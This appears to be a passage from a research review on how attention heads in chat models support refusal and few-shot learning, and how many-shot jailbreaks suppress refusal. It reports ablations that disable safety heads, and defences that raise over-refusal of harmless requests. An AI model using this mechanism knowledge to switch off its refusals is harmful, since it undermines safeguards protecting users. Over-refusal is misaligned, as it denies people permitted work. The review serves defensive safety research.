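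The methods also test heads at different tokens in the prompt. The function-vector score is computed by replacing a head's output at the last token. Making a head's attention uniform changes its output at every token, so this can reveal a head that matters at an earlier token, such as a harmful word. Head 2.26 may be one. Huang and colleagues measured heads at the last token and selected them based on their output, so their method is closer to the search for function vectors. This is another reason to expect any overlap to be among their heads rather than in Zhou and colleagues' fixed groups.

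Head 2.26 could still contribute to few-shot learning without appearing on either few-shot list. An induction circuit needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and there is no reason to expect that head to score high for induction or function vectors. Head 2.26 is early enough to be a previous-token head, although nobody has reported that it is one. The only way to tell whether few-shot learning depends on it would be to disable it and measure few-shot accuracy.

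Function-vector scores come from prompts that show a task through examples. The requests that models refuse usually describe the task in words, and models may use different heads to represent a task described this way. Safety heads might overlap more with those heads than with the ones Todd and colleagues list, so a finding of no overlap with their list would apply only to learning from examples.

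### Does removing safety heads spare few-shot learning?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that safety heads can affect safety with little effect on helpfulness. After ablation, Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy fell only a little on five benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), and ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions). The result was similar when they replaced the safety head with the average of all heads.

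They also compared the ablated model with versions pruned using SparseGPT and Wanda. The model with uniform attention in its safety heads usually did better than the pruned models, and the model with scaled-down head outputs roughly matched them. Pruning removes weights throughout a model, so doing better than a pruned model is a modest standard for an ablation that changes a few heads.

All five benchmarks were zero-shot, so they could have missed a loss of few-shot learning. For instance, when Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads, a test without examples would have missed much of the damage on most of their language tasks.

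*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* checks general ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting and other explicit instructions. Both benchmarks broaden the evidence, but they have the same limitation. MMLU prompts often include a few worked questions, but the model can already answer multiple-choice questions, so the examples do not teach it a new task. Swapping word pairs or applying an invented rule would test in-context learning better.

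Zhou and colleagues provide anecdotal evidence about learning from context. They gave the ablated model a long system prompt that told it to avoid harmful content, followed by a harmful request. In the examples they selected, the model returned part of the system prompt instead of refusing or answering. They describe this as a crash caused by conflicting instructions.

The model's repetition of part of a prompt suggests that the ablation left copying intact. We would expect this from a model whose induction heads still work, since copying earlier text is their best-known function. The repetition could also be a sign that the model had lost some ability to use its context, but a few selected replies can't establish that, and they are little evidence of whether the model could still infer a task from examples.

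Zhou and colleagues' test with Llama-2's official template is also ambiguous. They take the rise in harmful answers to mean that the ablation can also reduce the safety that comes from in-context learning. But the system prompt was only an instruction to be a helpful assistant, which gave the model little safety guidance to learn from. The loss of refusal therefore probably came mostly from damage to what the model had learned in training.

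### The missing two-way test

The existing ablations each cover part of the question. The table sets out what they show, leaving out prompts that contain harmful examples.

| Heads removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Zero-shot accuracy | 10-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety heads | falls (Zhou and colleagues) | falls slightly (Zhou and colleagues) | no published result |
| Function-vector heads | no published result | no published result | falls (Yin and Steinhardt) |
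| Induction heads | no published result | usually falls less than 10-shot accuracy (Crosbie and Shutova) | falls, but no more than with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters if function-vector heads remain (Yin and Steinhardt) |

Filling the gaps requires one model and one set of prompts for every row. Llama-2-7b-chat is the obvious choice, since it has the best-documented safety heads. The test would have five steps:

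1. Score all 1,024 heads in the chat model for induction, for function vectors and for refusal. Use at least two refusal rankings, such as the effect of uniform attention and the projection onto the refusal direction.
2. Remove the top safety heads, sparing any that are in the top 2% for induction or function vectors. Measure accuracy on harmless tasks with ten examples and with none, as well as refusal.
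3. Remove the top function-vector heads, sparing the top safety heads, and take the same measurements. Then do the same for induction heads.
4. If any heads are on both a safety list and a few-shot list, remove only those.
5. Repeat each removal with random heads matched for layer and output size.

The fourth step matters because excluding heads can empty a short list. If head 2.26 is in the top 2% for induction, the second step would leave it intact, and refusal might hardly change. That would suggest a shared head accounts for most of the effect on refusal, but the experiment would not have tested that head itself.

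Distinguishing a loss of few-shot learning from general damage requires measuring accuracy without examples as well as with them. Suppose the intact model gets 30% of the answers right with no examples and 80% with ten, so the examples add 50 points. If removing safety heads lowers these figures to 20% and 70%, the examples still add 50 points, and the model has become worse at the tasks overall. If the figures are 29% and 55%, the examples add only 26 points, which is a loss of few-shot learning. The matched random heads show how much change to expect from removing any heads at those depths.

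If a model produces nonsense after its few-shot heads are removed, a search for refusal phrases could count the nonsense as compliance. The refusal test should also include harmless requests, in case the model starts to refuse everything. It should run with and without a system prompt, because a model may need few-shot heads to follow safety instructions in the prompt but not for refusals it learned in training.

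The safety heads and the few-shot heads should each undergo both kinds of ablation. The original studies made the safety heads' attention uniform but replaced the few-shot heads' outputs with an average. If each group received only its original ablation, a difference between their results could come from the ablations rather than the heads.

The harmless tasks should include some that depend on induction. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are suited to function-vector heads, so removing a safety head that is also an induction head might do little damage to performance on them. Bajaj and colleagues used a recall task that does test induction. The prompt shows lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model has to copy a new list. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the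 task even with no heads removed, so a researcher would first have to check that Llama-2 can do it.

Induction heads also matter more in some architectures than in others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training or pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. It removes induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then does the reverse. Removing a larger share of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the models with added or repeated layers than in the ordinary one. A result about overlap in Llama-2 might therefore not hold for models with a different design.

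Removing too few heads could also hide a connection. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removes the five strongest induction heads from several models and finds that this eliminates between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repeated text. The figure was lowest in GPT-2-large, where other heads evidently compensated. Removing five safety heads could likewise leave 10-shot accuracy unchanged even if those heads normally contribute to it. Researchers should therefore remove heads in increasing numbers, as Yin and Steinhardt did, and compare safety heads with matched random heads at each level.

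Even a much smaller experiment would be informative. Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot evaluation has 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, and most of the answers are a word or two long. Running those 1,900 prompts on Llama-2-7b-chat, first with head 2.26 intact and then with its attention made uniform, would show whether the model also needs this head to learn from examples. Repeating this with heads 12.0, 12.1, 16.0 and 16.30 would test the four named heads most likely to serve both functions.

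## How do harmful examples in a prompt act on these heads?

A long run of harmful examples could suppress refusal in two ways. Few-shot heads could detect the pattern of compliance and lead the model to continue it, or safety heads could lose the signal that normally leads to a refusal. Both could happen in the same prompt. Researchers have evidence for parts of each account, but nobody appears to have recorded how individual safety heads and few-shot heads respond as harmful examples accumulate.

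Suppose a model refuses whenever its safety signal is stronger than its push to comply. The invented numbers below illustrate three ways 64 harmful examples could change the outcome.

| Condition | Safety signal | Push to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6 | 1 | refuses |
| Examples act only on few-shot heads | 6 | 7 | answers |
| Examples act only on safety heads | 0.5 | 1 | answers |
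| Examples act on both | 4 | 5 | answers |

The attack success rate would be the same in the last three rows, so measuring it would not distinguish them. But the difference matters for a defence, because shielding the safety heads would not help if the examples act only on few-shot heads.

### Attention to the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention models pay to a harmful request when other text surrounds it. For each head h, they computed an attention rate:

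AR(h) = p(h, request with surrounding text) / p(h, request alone)

Here p is the total attention the head puts on the request's tokens from the last token of the prompt. If a head puts 0.40 of its attention on a request sent alone and 0.10 on the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, its attention rate is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

They calculated this rate for every head in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 requests from AdvBench. The rate fell during several kinds of attack, and they named this decline attention slipping. During an attack that uses no examples, the median rate in Gemma 2 9B dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as the attack improved.

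Hu and colleagues ran a small many-shot test, with at most eight examples because longer prompts exceeded the available memory. They started with the complete prompt and replaced a random share of the examples' text with a placeholder, rather than adding examples one at a time. As they reduced this share from 100% to 0%, attention to the request fell and the attack success rate rose.

This design keeps prompt length roughly constant, so the fall in attention cannot be due to length alone. Something about the examples' content draws attention away from the request, although part of the effect could arise because a repeated placeholder attracts unusually little attention. The result may not carry over to prompts with hundreds of examples, like those Anil and colleagues used.

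The experiment also shows little about safety heads, because it pools all heads. Most heads have little effect on refusal, so the median attention could fall while the few that matter keep attending to the request. Attention falls as the attack succeeds more often, but the loss of attention may not be the cause. Hu and colleagues found that sharpening attention makes attacks less successful, but they offer two explanations. Attention might concentrate on the request and trigger a refusal, or it might concentrate on the surrounding text, so that the model never gives a relevant harmful answer.

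### How far can dilution explain the loss of refusal?

Because a head's attention weights always add up to one, adding text can reduce the request's share even if the head scores the request exactly as before. In a toy case, the request has a weight of 8 before softmax divides by the total, the other tokens have a combined weight of 2, and each example adds 0.5. With n examples, the request's share is

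8 / (8 + 2 + 0.5n)

| Harmful examples | Total weight | Request's share of attention | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 14 | 57% | 0.71 |
| 64 | 42 | 19% | 0.24 |
| 256 | 138 | 6% | 0.07 |

Dilution affects some heads much more than others. If a highly selective head gave the request a weight of 800 instead of 8, the request would still receive 96% of the head's attention with 64 examples. Safety heads might be selective enough to avoid most of the loss, but only measuring them could show whether they are.

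A head's response to harm could also weaken less than its attention to the final request, because the examples contain harmful requests too. Suppose half of each example's weight falls on its harmful question. With 64 examples, the toy head then puts 24 of its 42 units of weight, or 57%, on harmful text. If the head responds to harmful text anywhere in the prompt, its output would fall by much less than its attention to the final request, which drops from 80% to 19%.

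If dilution were the whole explanation, harmless examples would weaken refusal as much as harmful ones of the same length. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in four models by mixing harmful and harmless examples. They presented the examples as earlier turns in the conversation, cut each to at most 2,000 characters, and then gave the model one of 1,404 harmful requests.

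One experiment held the total number of examples at fixed values between 4 and 128 and varied how many were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the harmful share grew, so for these models the content of the examples matters as well as their number. GPT-OSS-20B changed little and refused most requests throughout.

In another experiment, they fixed the number of harmful examples, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32, and added N_b harmless ones before them. They fitted the results with

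logit P(comply) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive β₂ means that harmless examples make the model more likely to answer a harmful request. The estimates were −0.178 for Llama, −0.201 for Gemma and 0.032 for GPT-OSS, and OLMo showed no clear effect. For Llama, a β₂ of −0.178 means that adding 31 harmless examples would lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 35%.

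If the examples simply diluted the request, Llama and Gemma should have shown the opposite result. However, harmless examples also take attention away from the harmful ones, which could weaken the pattern that few-shot heads pick up. The experiment is therefore evidence against dilution as a complete explanation, but dilution could still contribute.

The order of the examples matters too. With 32 of each kind, the models other than GPT-OSS complied most when the harmful examples came immediately before the request. Compliance differed between the most and least effective orders by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Reordering the examples doesn't change the result of the toy calculation. Few-shot heads could produce the order effect if they attend more to recent examples, but Dai and Patel measured only the models' replies.

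They also tested whether models copy the format of the examples. When every example's answer began with "Answer:", Llama used the same opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so the heads that copy format can evidently operate without preventing refusal. When the examples began with an offer to help, Gemma copied the phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Refusal in Gemma seems to override other patterns in the prompt, so results about how these heads interact in Llama might not apply to Gemma.

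### Heads that copy wrong answers from examples

The best evidence that particular heads carry an unwanted pattern comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested language models on mislabelled classification tasks, not harmful requests. In one task, the model had to sort objects into plants, sports and animals, but the examples consistently used the wrong category, so every plant might be labelled "sport".

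With 40 mislabelled examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correctly labelled ones. The model was partly following the wrong labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it was about twice as likely as with no examples to choose the particular wrong label that the examples taught.

To find where this happens, the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, as the model normally does only at the end. In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and incorrect examples was similar until about layer 13, then diverged on almost all the tasks. They then zeroed either the attention heads or the MLP blocks after layer 16.

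| Components zeroed in GPT-J | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late MLP blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late heads therefore account for much of the drop in accuracy that wrong labels cause in GPT-J. This did not hold in the larger GPT-NeoX, where zeroing late heads slightly reduced accuracy with wrong labels.

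The researchers next looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of similar examples. For a task with L possible labels, they scored each head by

PM(h) = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (L − 1)

If there are three labels and the new object is a plant, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of other plants and a total of 0.2 on the labels of sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. This resembles an induction score, but it matches objects of the same class rather than identical tokens.

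Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. Zeroing five random heads had little effect and sometimes widened the gap. The heads' scores came only from the plants, sports and animals task, which was not among the 14, so the heads seem to copy labels across many kinds of classification.

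The five heads' outputs support this interpretation. On the task used to select them, they raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with about zero for random heads. Halawi and colleagues named the five heads false induction heads.

When the examples were correct, removing these heads lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average, though by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. Halawi and colleagues take such results as a sign that models often process normal and unwanted behaviour differently.

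Another possible reason the ablation does little harm when the labels are correct is that GPT-J can often classify these texts without any examples, so it may gain little from copying the labels. The same five heads could be essential for a harmless task with invented labels, where the examples are the only source of the answer. Testing the ablation on such a task would show whether the heads specialise in copying errors or copy whatever labels the examples contain.

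A researcher could also easily check how far these heads overlap with known few-shot heads by comparing them with the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified in GPT-J. Even a complete match would not show whether the same heads affect refusal. The wrong labels compete with the model's knowledge about plants, and GPT-J has no safety training, so it lacks the trained tendency to refuse that a harmful example would compete with.

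### Heads that favour continuing over refusing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* identifies heads that work against refusal in a safety-trained model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its prompts contain a single harmful request and no examples. The request is arranged so that the model is more likely to continue the text than to respond to it.

The paper first looks for influential heads by copying each head's output from a successful jailbreak prompt into a run that ends in refusal. It then zeroes the ten most influential heads one at a time under the jailbreak prompt. It classifies a head as a safety head if removing it raises the attack success rate, as with head 27.7, and as a continuation head if removing it lowers the rate, as with head 13.17. Neither head is among the seven safety heads that other groups reported in this model.

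The table gives the attack success rate after zeroing one to three heads of each kind.

| Collection (rate with no heads zeroed) | Type of head | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (16.0%) | safety | 20.8% | 27.1% | 34.0% |
| AdvBench | continuation | 14.8% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| AdvBench | random | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (26.0%) | safety | 28.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
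| JailbreakBench | continuation | 22.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| JailbreakBench | random | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Malicious Instruct (58.0%) | safety | 66.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Malicious Instruct | continuation | 46.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Malicious Instruct | random | 56.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

Each group's effect has the same direction in all three collections. However, the comparison with random heads is less informative than it looks, because the paper grouped the heads by how zeroing them changes the attack success rate on these same collections. The safety and continuation rows were therefore likely to move in opposite directions, and the selection may exaggerate the size of the changes. Choosing the heads on one collection and testing them on another would avoid this problem.

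When the researchers multiplied the outputs of three continuation heads by five, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 16.0% to 64.2%. Doing the same to three safety heads lowered it to 4.4%. Strengthening continuation heads can evidently overcome refusal even when no safety head is disabled. However, a fivefold increase may be far more than a real prompt produces.

This experiment also doesn't show that the safety heads kept working normally. Head 27.7 is 14 layers after head 13.17, so it reads a residual stream that 13.17 has already changed. Strengthening a continuation head could therefore weaken the signal from a later safety head. The push to comply and the loss of the safety signal would then be steps in one process.

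Continuation heads may not be induction heads, although both help a model continue earlier text. The paper reports neither induction nor function-vector scores for its continuation heads, and its prompts contain no series of examples to copy. The heads could instead support ordinary fluent writing. Head 13.17 is in the part of the network where most of Llama 2's function-vector heads are, but so are many heads with other functions.

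One test would be to score the continuation heads on repeated random tokens and on few-shot tasks. Another would be to zero them in prompts with increasing numbers of harmful examples. If continuation heads carry the many-shot pattern, zeroing them should restore more of the lost refusals as the number of examples rises. The paper leaves multi-turn attacks to future work.

### How a request's representation drifts

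Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how the residual stream changes as harmful examples accumulate. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same final harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

To plot these activations, they ran harmful and harmless prompts without examples and found the two directions along which the activations varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate regions on this two-dimensional map. With one example, the fixed request was in the harmful region, where the models usually refuse. It moved steadily towards the harmless region as the number of examples grew, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side.

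This is the most direct evidence that harmful examples progressively change how a model represents the same request. The change could come from a gradual loss of the safety signal or a growing push to comply, since either could move the final activation in the same direction. Chen and colleagues did not trace the change to individual heads.

The map may also overstate how closely the drift tracks refusal. With 16 examples, all of Qwen's activations were on the harmless side, but even with 32 to 256 examples, Qwen answered no more than 39.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another standard collection. The request on the map may have been easier to jailbreak than most, or a model may still refuse a request whose activation has crossed the boundary.

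Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with harmless examples, which would show how much of the drift comes from having any examples at all. They built the map from isolated prompts, and a long conversation could shift the activation for reasons unrelated to harm. Dai and Patel's results suggest that, if the map captures refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, harmless examples should leave the request in the harmful region.

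Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which harmful examples change the model's activations much as training on them would. Their approximation for the change in activation Z for request x is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where N is the number of examples, Lᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i, the gradients ∇ describe how Z and Lᵢ respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size. The formula gives a direction for the drift, but it doesn't explain why the drift grows. Because it averages over the examples, 16 examples with the same gradient would move the activation no further than one, unless η also increased with N.

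The paper also suggests that a single refusal example would have an unusually strong effect on safety-critical heads. It uses this idea to motivate a defence but does not measure those heads.

### Measured and inferred links

The chain from few-shot heads to lost refusal has several links, and the evidence for them comes from different models and kinds of prompt.

| Proposed link | Status | Evidence or gap |
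|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples draw attention away from the request | measured | up to eight examples, with all heads pooled (Hu and colleagues) |
| Safety heads lose their signal as examples accumulate | inferred | no published measurements of individual safety heads |
| Some heads copy an unwanted pattern from examples | measured for wrong labels | GPT-J, with no harmful requests (Halawi and colleagues) |
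| The same or similar heads copy harmful compliance | inferred | no published ablation with harmful examples |
| Some heads push a chat model towards answering | measured | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no examples (*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*) |
| Those heads are induction or function-vector heads | inferred | no published scores |
| A fixed request drifts away from the refusal region | measured | up to 16 examples in two models (Chen and colleagues) |
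| Few-shot heads cause the drift | inferred | no published ablation |

Yin and colleagues come closest to measuring the second link. They described adversarially compromised heads, which contribute less to refusal when a jailbreak succeeds, but did not test how these heads respond as the number of examples grows.

Activation patching could test the inferred links directly. A researcher would record the safety heads' outputs at the end of a harmful request given alone, then copy them into the end of the same request when it follows 64 harmful examples. In a separate run, the researcher would replace the few-shot heads' outputs with those from a prompt that has 64 harmless examples and the same final request.

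Each possibility would give a different pair of results with the toy numbers from the start of this section, assuming that harmless examples leave the push to comply at 1.

| What the harmful examples act on | Safety heads' outputs restored | Few-shot heads' outputs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot heads only | 6 against 7: answers | 6 against 1: refuses |
| Safety heads only | 6 against 1: refuses | 0.5 against 1: answers |
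| Both | 6 against 5: refuses | 4 against 1: refuses |

Real results could be less clear, because changing an early head also changes the input to later heads. Measuring the projection onto the refusal direction after each replacement would help reveal these effects, even when the model's reply stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B would be a practical choice, since Hu and colleagues, Dai and Patel, and Chen and colleagues all tested it.

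## Can safety heads be protected without disabling benign few-shot learning?

It may be possible to protect safety heads without disabling benign few-shot learning, but no published study appears to have tested this. Several defences that act on attention heads make models harder to jailbreak with little change on standard benchmarks, but none of these was tested for whether the model could still learn a new task from examples. The only defence that was, a 2025 method against many-shot jailbreaking, did not target particular heads.

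The benchmarks can't fill this gap. Where these studies report scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, they don't state alongside the scores how many worked examples the prompt contained. Even with that number, MMLU would be a weak test of few-shot learning.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues tried to make refusal harder to disable by training more heads to support it. They had found that different jailbreaks weaken different heads in Llama-2. One kind of attack reduced head 12.1's projection onto the refusal direction to almost zero but increased head 16.15's. If many heads carried the refusal signal, weakening a few should do less to disable refusal.

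Their method, attention head-level dropout, switches off random heads during training. Each head's output is multiplied by a mask:

m = 0 with probability β, and 1/(1 − β) otherwise

With β = 0.5, the toy head that writes (3.0, 1.5) would write nothing on half of the training passes and (6.0, 3.0) on the other half, so its average output stays the same. The mask covers every head in every layer and is the same for all tokens within a pass.

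Training that penalises refusal failures under head dropout favours spreading the refusal signal across heads. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 2, and dropout removes each head independently half the time. If one head supplies a signal of 6, refusal fails on 50% of passes. If six heads supply 1 each, refusal fails only when fewer than two heads remain, which happens on about 11% of passes.

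Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models for ten epochs on two sets of data. One contained 256 harmful instructions with the model's own replies, which were presumably refusals for the most part. The other contained harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, again with the model's own replies. The training loss was

L = 0.2 · L(harmful, β = 0.5) + 0.8 · L(harmless, β = 0)

Dropout was therefore active only on the harmful data. Lower dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could cause overfitting and noticeably worsen performance on ordinary tasks.

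After training, the share of harmful replies rose much more gradually as Huang and colleagues removed the heads with the largest projections. They computed a new refusal direction for each trained model, so an outdated direction does not explain the slower rise. Another possible explanation is that the projection had become a poorer guide to which heads matter, so removing the top-ranked heads did less damage. Removing random heads from the trained models would help to separate the two explanations.

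The jailbreak results are striking. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies under four automated attacks, before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

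These figures compare each trained model with the original, not with a model fine-tuned on the same data without dropout, so some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training alone. None of the four attacks is a many-shot attack.

Scores on ordinary tests changed little. MMLU scores fell by about one point in three models and rose by 0.1 in Qwen2. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests changed by at most 2.4 points in any model. Huang and colleagues also ran BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, which researchers often run with a few worked examples, and scores changed by less than two points. The examples in these tests mainly show how to set out the reasoning, so the results are only slightly better evidence about few-shot learning than the MMLU results.

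Dropout probably reaches the few-shot heads. On an average pass through the harmful data, about 10 of 20 function-vector heads are off and the other 10 have their outputs doubled. To refuse reliably despite this, the model has to put refusal signals into heads that did not carry them before, and few-shot heads are as available as any others. Dropout could therefore create an overlap that the original model did not have. The harmless half of the data offers only partial protection. It comes from Alpaca, which consists of single instructions without examples, so training never directly penalises a loss of few-shot ability.

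Scoring every head for induction and function vectors before and after training would show whether this happens. The comparison would also need a model trained on the same data without dropout, since any fine-tuning can change these scores.

### Damping the heads that an attack relies on

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, weakened heads that help an attack succeed instead of strengthening those that support refusal. They studied a jailbreak that depends on the grammatical tense of a request. For each model, they traced which heads influenced the reply in successful and failed attempts, and selected those that appeared only in successful ones. This gave 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 to 10 in three other models.

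Setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for random heads. The selected heads therefore contribute to the attack's success, but removing them left most of the vulnerability in place.

Park and colleagues next trained a scaling vector for each head. A head's weighted average of values has many components, or channels, and the vector multiplies each one by its own factor:

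H′ = H ⊙ s

Here H is the weighted average, s is the scaling vector and ⊙ multiplies them channel by channel. If H is (3.0, 1.5) and s is (0.2, 1), the result is (0.6, 1.5), so the intervention damps one channel and leaves the other unchanged. With 128 channels per head, Llama-3.1-8B needs only 1,408 scaling factors. Park and colleagues trained these factors to make the model refuse the jailbreak prompts, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

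In the last step, which they call preventative fine-tuning, they kept the scaling vectors in place while fine-tuning the rest of the model to refuse, then removed the vectors. They reasoned that, with the vulnerable route already damped, the model would have to learn to refuse by other routes. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentages. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but difficult requests that the model refuses.

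| Version of the model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Selected heads removed | 29 | 34.7 | 65.2 |
| Selected heads scaled | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Selected heads scaled, then fine-tuning | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Random heads scaled | 25 | 43.3 | 67.4 |
| Random heads scaled, then fine-tuning | 5 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusal data | 3 | 80.3 | 67.7 |

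Fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate whichever heads it starts from. Choosing the right heads mainly reduces the side effects, and even then over-refusal more than doubles. The full method also lowered the success rate of two other kinds of attack on this model, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 13%. In Gemma 2 9B, scaling alone cut MMLU from 72.2 to 50.3, and the full method restored it. Scaling can cause this kind of damage because its training data contained only jailbreak prompts and refusals, so nothing in training penalized damping channels that the model needs for other things.

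Nine of the 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 10 to 19. Function-vector heads also tend to be in the middle of a network, so some of the 11 could be among them, although similar depth is weak evidence. Park and colleagues did not test few-shot learning. High over-refusal would complicate such a test, because a model might fail a ten-shot hate-speech task by refusing to classify offensive sentences, even though its few-shot heads still work.

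*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* damps a different kind of head, one that suppresses refusal in reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper trains a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the residual stream how likely the model is to refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the residual stream at one token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. In poorly aligned models, the estimated probability stays high through most of the reasoning and drops sharply at the final tokens before the answer. To find the heads responsible for the drop, the paper applies the probe separately to each head's output at those tokens.

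Most of the heads that lower the estimate are in the deeper layers. In one of the models, a distilled version of Llama 8B, the 3% of heads whose removal brought harmful replies below 10% would number about 31. With all its heads, this model gave harmful replies to 32% of one standard set of requests. Removing more than 3% could make the output collapse, so the experiment used that as the limit when generating replies.

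The paper does not report benchmark scores for the models with heads removed, so the effect of removal on benchmark performance is unknown. But it notes that an activation can combine signals for several tasks, which makes it hard to intervene on one without disturbing the others, so there is reason to expect some loss. The paper proposes fine-tuning as a more practical remedy, using the 700 examples with the largest drop in the refusal estimate. In the Llama model, this lowered the rate from 32% to 5% and reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 42.7% to 41.7%. However, this fine-tuning does not protect or damp any particular heads.

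Partial damping can also be unreliable. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared removing heads entirely with making milder changes, such as multiplying their outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. The milder changes had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance with jailbreak prompts, even for heads that mattered when removed. Full removal worked much better. Of three quick screens for choosing the heads, the simplest worked best; it ranked heads by how much the size of their output changed.

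Park and colleagues, by contrast, got more from scaling than from removal, but they scaled heads differently. They learned a separate factor for each channel, while Gautam and colleagues multiplied a head's whole output by one fixed number. With separate factors, training can find a combination of channels that makes refusal more likely, which is impossible with a single factor. The two studies also chose heads in different ways and for different attacks.

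Gautam and colleagues checked that removing the heads did not make the model refuse everything. The model still behaved almost normally on harmless instructions, though they call the intervention coarse. Following an instruction is a different ability from learning a rule from ten examples, so this check does not settle the few-shot question either.

### Strengthening safety heads while the model writes

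The heads that help a model refuse and those that help it continue a harmful text pull its reply in opposite directions. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* turns this into a defence. For every token of the reply, it runs the model three times: once normally, once with the safety heads' outputs multiplied, and once with the continuation heads' outputs multiplied by the same factor. It then combines the three sets of logits:

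z = z(base) + α · [z(safety) − z(continuation)]

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model is choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure", and α is 0.5.

| Word | Base | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Sure | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

The model would normally begin with "Sure", but "Sorry" scores higher in the combined logits. No weights change, but each token takes three forward passes instead of one.

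To avoid this extra computation, the paper trains a second version of the model to imitate the steered one. Using the steered model's replies to AdvBench requests, it adjusts a small set of added weights until the new model's word probabilities match the steered model's. The new version needs only one pass per token. The table gives attack success rates on two collections left out of this training, along with scores on MMLU and IFEval, the test of explicit instructions. All figures are percentages.

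| Model and version | JailbreakBench | Malicious Instruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 26 | 58 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Steered with random heads | 24 | 53 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Steered | 11 | 10 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Distilled | 9 | 12 | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 8 | 10 | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 36 | 68 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Steered with random heads | 30 | 67 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
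| Steered | 9 | 7 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distilled | 8 | 5 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18 | 11 | 70.6 | 59.2 |

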